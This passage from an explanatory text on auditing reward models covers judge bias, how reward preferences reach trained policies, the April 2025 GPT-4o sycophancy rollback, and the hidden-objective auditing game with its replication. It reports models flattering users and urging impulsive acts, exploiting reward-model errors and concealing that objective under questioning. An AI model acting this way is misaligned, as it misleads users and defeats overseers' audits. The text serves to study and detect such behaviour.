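Many audits use a language model to name features, apply rules or classify answers, and its judgements can be wrong at random or in one direction. Random errors are common. In the comparison of written rules described earlier, even a single model contradicted its previous verdict about a fifth of the time.

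Errors of this kind usually hide an effect. If a rule correctly predicts 75% of annotators' choices, but the judge misapplies it at random in 20% of pairs, the measured accuracy is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

Repeating each judgement and taking the majority reduces the problem.

Repetition doesn't help if the judge is biased toward one side. Suppose a judge is more likely to call an answer "balanced" when it defends abortion rights than when it opposes them. An audit could then report that annotators like balance when they actually like one side's conclusion. To test for this, an auditor can write pairs of answers with the same structure and opposite conclusions, and check whether the judge calls each side's answers balanced equally often.

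A second judge from another developer can reveal some of the remaining errors. In *SEAL*, agreement between judges was good for harmlessness but sometimes absent for sentiment and eloquence, so the auditor has to measure it separately for each feature. Two judges may also agree because similar training data gave them the same tendencies.

The same check would help with the rubrics of Sodhi and colleagues, which may partly be fitted to the tendencies of the one judge used in the search. If a rubric reproduces far fewer of the reward model's choices with another judge, its text isn't a reliable description of the reward model.

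Human review is still necessary for contested features. Reviewers from different sides of the question should label a random sample without seeing the judge's answers. With 100 items and 90% agreement, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. If religious and secular reviewers disagree about which answers are balanced, the auditor should report both sets of results, because a majority vote would settle the question under study.

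### From the reward to the policy

A correct finding about a reward model may still be a poor guide to the policy trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared policies trained with different reward models. In one group of eight reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the scores of the policies trained with them ranged only from 59.5 to 60.7. The highest-scoring policy was trained with the reward model that had the lowest benchmark score.

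How much a reward model's preference changes the policy depends on what the reference model already writes and on the drift penalty. Suppose the reference model uses "unborn child" in 1% of its answers about abortion and "fetus" in the rest, and the reward model scores answers with "unborn child" 0.5 points higher. The formula for the ideal policy then multiplies the odds of "unborn child" by exp(0.5/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty.

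| Drift penalty β | Odds multiplied by | Answers with "unborn child" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 60% |

The reward model and the audit finding are the same in both rows. An auditor who doesn't know β can't say whether the preference would be barely noticeable in the answers or would dominate them.

The most direct test is to train two policies with the same prompts and random seeds, one on the original reward and the other on a reward from which the developer has removed the suspected preference. If "unborn child" becomes more common only in the first, the preference has reached the policy. To study the effect of scale alone, an auditor can use the method of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), which reduced the differences between responses' rewards while keeping their order, and then trained a policy on the result.

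Another check takes less compute because it requires no training. The auditor samples 16 responses to each prompt from the policy and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. If "unborn child" is no more common among the kept responses than among all the sampled responses, training on these scores is unlikely to change its frequency much.

### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up signal

A value in a reward has reached a trained model and, through it, a very large number of users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

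The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how memory and newer data were used. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers.

An invented example shows how this can happen without any change to the main reward. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, while user ratings put the flattering answer 1.5 points ahead. If the main reward has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.5 points, but if the weights are 0.5 each, the flattering answer leads by 0.25. The value judgement is in the weights, as it is in a feed, so an audit of either signal alone would have missed it.

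OpenAI's tests before the launch generally looked good. None of its deployment tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. A small trial with real users was also positive, but its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that were used in the reward. Behaviour that a reward signal encourages will tend to score well on a test that uses the same signal. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

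By Sunday 27 April the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The cause of the failure is less certain than the failure itself. OpenAI's shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account attributes it to several changes and calls this an early assessment. Neither gives the weights or reports a training run without the new signal, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

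The verdict depends on the choice of standard here too. The update passed when judged by users' immediate approval but failed when judged by OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to long-term satisfaction and treat problems with personality or honesty as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

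### A policy that learned about reward errors

A policy can also learn more from a flawed reward than the behaviours it was rewarded for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find it. They first trained the model on invented documents about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of these errors and left the other five out of this stage.

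The trained model also exploited the five held-out errors. Reading the documents was not enough to raise the rate, which rose only after the model was rewarded for exploiting the other errors. An auditor who tests a trained model only for the behaviours it was rewarded for could therefore miss related ones.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. The three with access to the model and its training data worked out that its objective was to score highly with reward models. The fourth, which could only query it, did not. The successful teams found the few documents that described the errors, with methods including sparse autoencoders and aggressive questioning. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search by text similarity could have replaced the autoencoders the fastest team used.

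This is encouraging evidence for audits with access to data, but real preference data rarely contain a written statement of the fault. A preference for the word "fetus", for example, would be spread over thousands of labels. The comparison with the fourth team is also hard to generalise from, because the researchers had trained the model to conceal its objective and the teams differed in size and experience.

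*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, December 2025) reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B, using DPO instead of reinforcement learning. The replica's behaviour also extended to the held-out errors. After it was trained to resist questioning, it almost never revealed its objective, even when the automated questioner had been told what to look for. Two unusual ways of prompting had exposed information about the errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of the original model's samples, but they failed on the replica.

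Looking inside the model was more promising. One feature of an existing sparse autoencoder was active where the model exploited errors, for example by recommending films or adding needless decimal places. It also responded to chemistry and technology. The researchers found the feature by examining the 20 most active features in a model whose objective they already knew. They ran no blinded teams and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

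### What an audit report should state

Other people can dispute an audit only if they know which choices the auditor made. The next table gives entries from an invented report on the wording of answers about abortion.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Standard | The developer's published rule that answers about abortion should not favour either side's vocabulary |
| Access | Scores from one dated version of the reward model; no weights, labels or drift penalty |
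| Prompts | 20 questions with three paraphrases each, chosen before scoring and published in full |
| Effect size | "Fetus" wins 64% of 400 matched pairs (95% interval 59% to 69%); in a control, "physician" beats "doctor" in 51% |
| Failed tests | 40 word pairs tested, three significant, one still significant in held-out data |
| Effect on the policy | Not tested |
| Remedy | The developer's policy team decides, after consulting clinicians and religious groups |

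The entry on failed tests affects how readers should interpret the 64%. If none of the 40 word pairs had a real difference, about two would still look significant by chance, so the three initial results are barely more than chance would produce. The one that was significant again in held-out data deserves more confidence. The report should also describe conditions that made the test easier or harder than real use, as Marks and colleagues do for their experiment.

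A reader can use the entry on access to see which objections the auditor could not have answered. In the example, someone with the weights could look for the features behind the preference, and someone with the labels could check whether annotators shared it. If the auditor publishes the individual scores, a critic who rejects the neutrality rule can apply a different standard to them.

The remedy needs its own entry because the measurements don't determine it. A developer could relabel pairs, drop them, change the weight of a signal or leave the model alone. The researchers who reversed 1,000 LMArena labels overruled the people who had voted, and OpenAI's staff decided to release the GPT-4o update and then to withdraw it. The company has said it is exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. The report should name whoever decides and give their reasons, since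 a seminarian and a clinic nurse could accept the same 64% and ask for opposite corrections.
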